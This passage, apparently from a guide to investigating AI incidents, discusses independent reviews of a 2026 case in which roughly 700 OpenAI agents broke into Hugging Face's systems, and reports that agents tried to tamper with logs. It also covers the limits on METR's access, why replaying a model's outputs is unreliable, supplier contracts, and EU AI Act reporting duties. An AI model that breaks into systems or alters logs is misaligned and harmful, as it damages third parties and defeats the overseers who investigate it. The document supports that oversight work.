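Outside investigators can find that an incident was much larger than it first seemed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People at first believed that one or two agents were responsible, but an independent review found that roughly 700 had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

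That review also shows how much an investigation depends on access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI could remove information from their account, but they state that, apart from the exceptions they note, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. METR (2026) explains that they had to go back for more records because the first set was incomplete. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

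The agreement between METR and Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both sides agree, and allows employees to share confidential information. Experience with other reviews suggests that readers should still check the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

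The NTSB has a much stronger position, since it can demand evidence by law and decides for itself what to publish. Even so, it depended on Uber for data and on Volvo for a simulation. It stayed independent by choosing the questions and checking the companies' answers against other sources. No public body has comparable powers and experience for AI incidents in general. The Decoder reported that METR has called for companies to record incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least to review the company's investigation. A review takes less work, but a reviewer who sees only the finished investigation may never learn of records that the company overlooked.

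### What AI makes harder

An AI model can give different outputs to the same input. If the hospital resends the patient's question three times, and the model gives the dangerous answer 15% of the time, there is a 61% chance that all three answers will look safe. Investigators might then wrongly conclude that the fault had gone. They would need 19 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

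Variation between runs can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays from that point. Someone who read only the original record might have attributed the stop to good judgement, when it was mostly luck.

A replay also requires the same model. If a supplier has updated the hospital's language model since the incident, investigators can learn little about the original answer from a safe answer today. The hospital can save its own classifier, but it usually can't copy a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to identify the version that produced each answer, keep old versions for a set period, and let investigators use them.

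Logs can be missing for ordinary reasons, such as privacy rules or the cost of storage. The Volvo recorded nothing about a system that was off. The hospital should log when its classifier is off, since "the classifier was not running" is easy to confuse with "the classifier found nothing". AI agents can also tamper with logs. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents tried to do so in the OpenAI incident, so a product should store its logs where the AI component cannot change them.

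When several suppliers are involved, each may hold part of the evidence and have a reason to blame the others. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a supply chain problem rather than four separate model failures. That describes the barrier fairly, but it doesn't fully explain the incidents, because different models behaved differently behind the same faulty barrier and the research model stopped once. In the invented hospital, one company might supply the language model, another the classifier and a third the nurse's app. Unless the contracts oblige all three to hand over their logs, nobody may be able to reconstruct the timeline.

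### The duty to investigate in EU law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

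The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. It may still switch off a dangerous product. It is less clear whether an urgent repair counts as part of an investigation, so a careful company would save an exact copy and inform the authorities before changing anything. Unlike a damaged machine, software can be copied, so investigators can experiment on one copy and leave another untouched.

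The duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should take effect with the postponed rules for those systems, in December 2027 at the earliest. But for medical devices, the Act leaves the reporting of injuries to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already has an almost identical ban on altering the device first. If the hospital assistant counted as a medical device in the EU, its manufacturer would have to follow that rule today.
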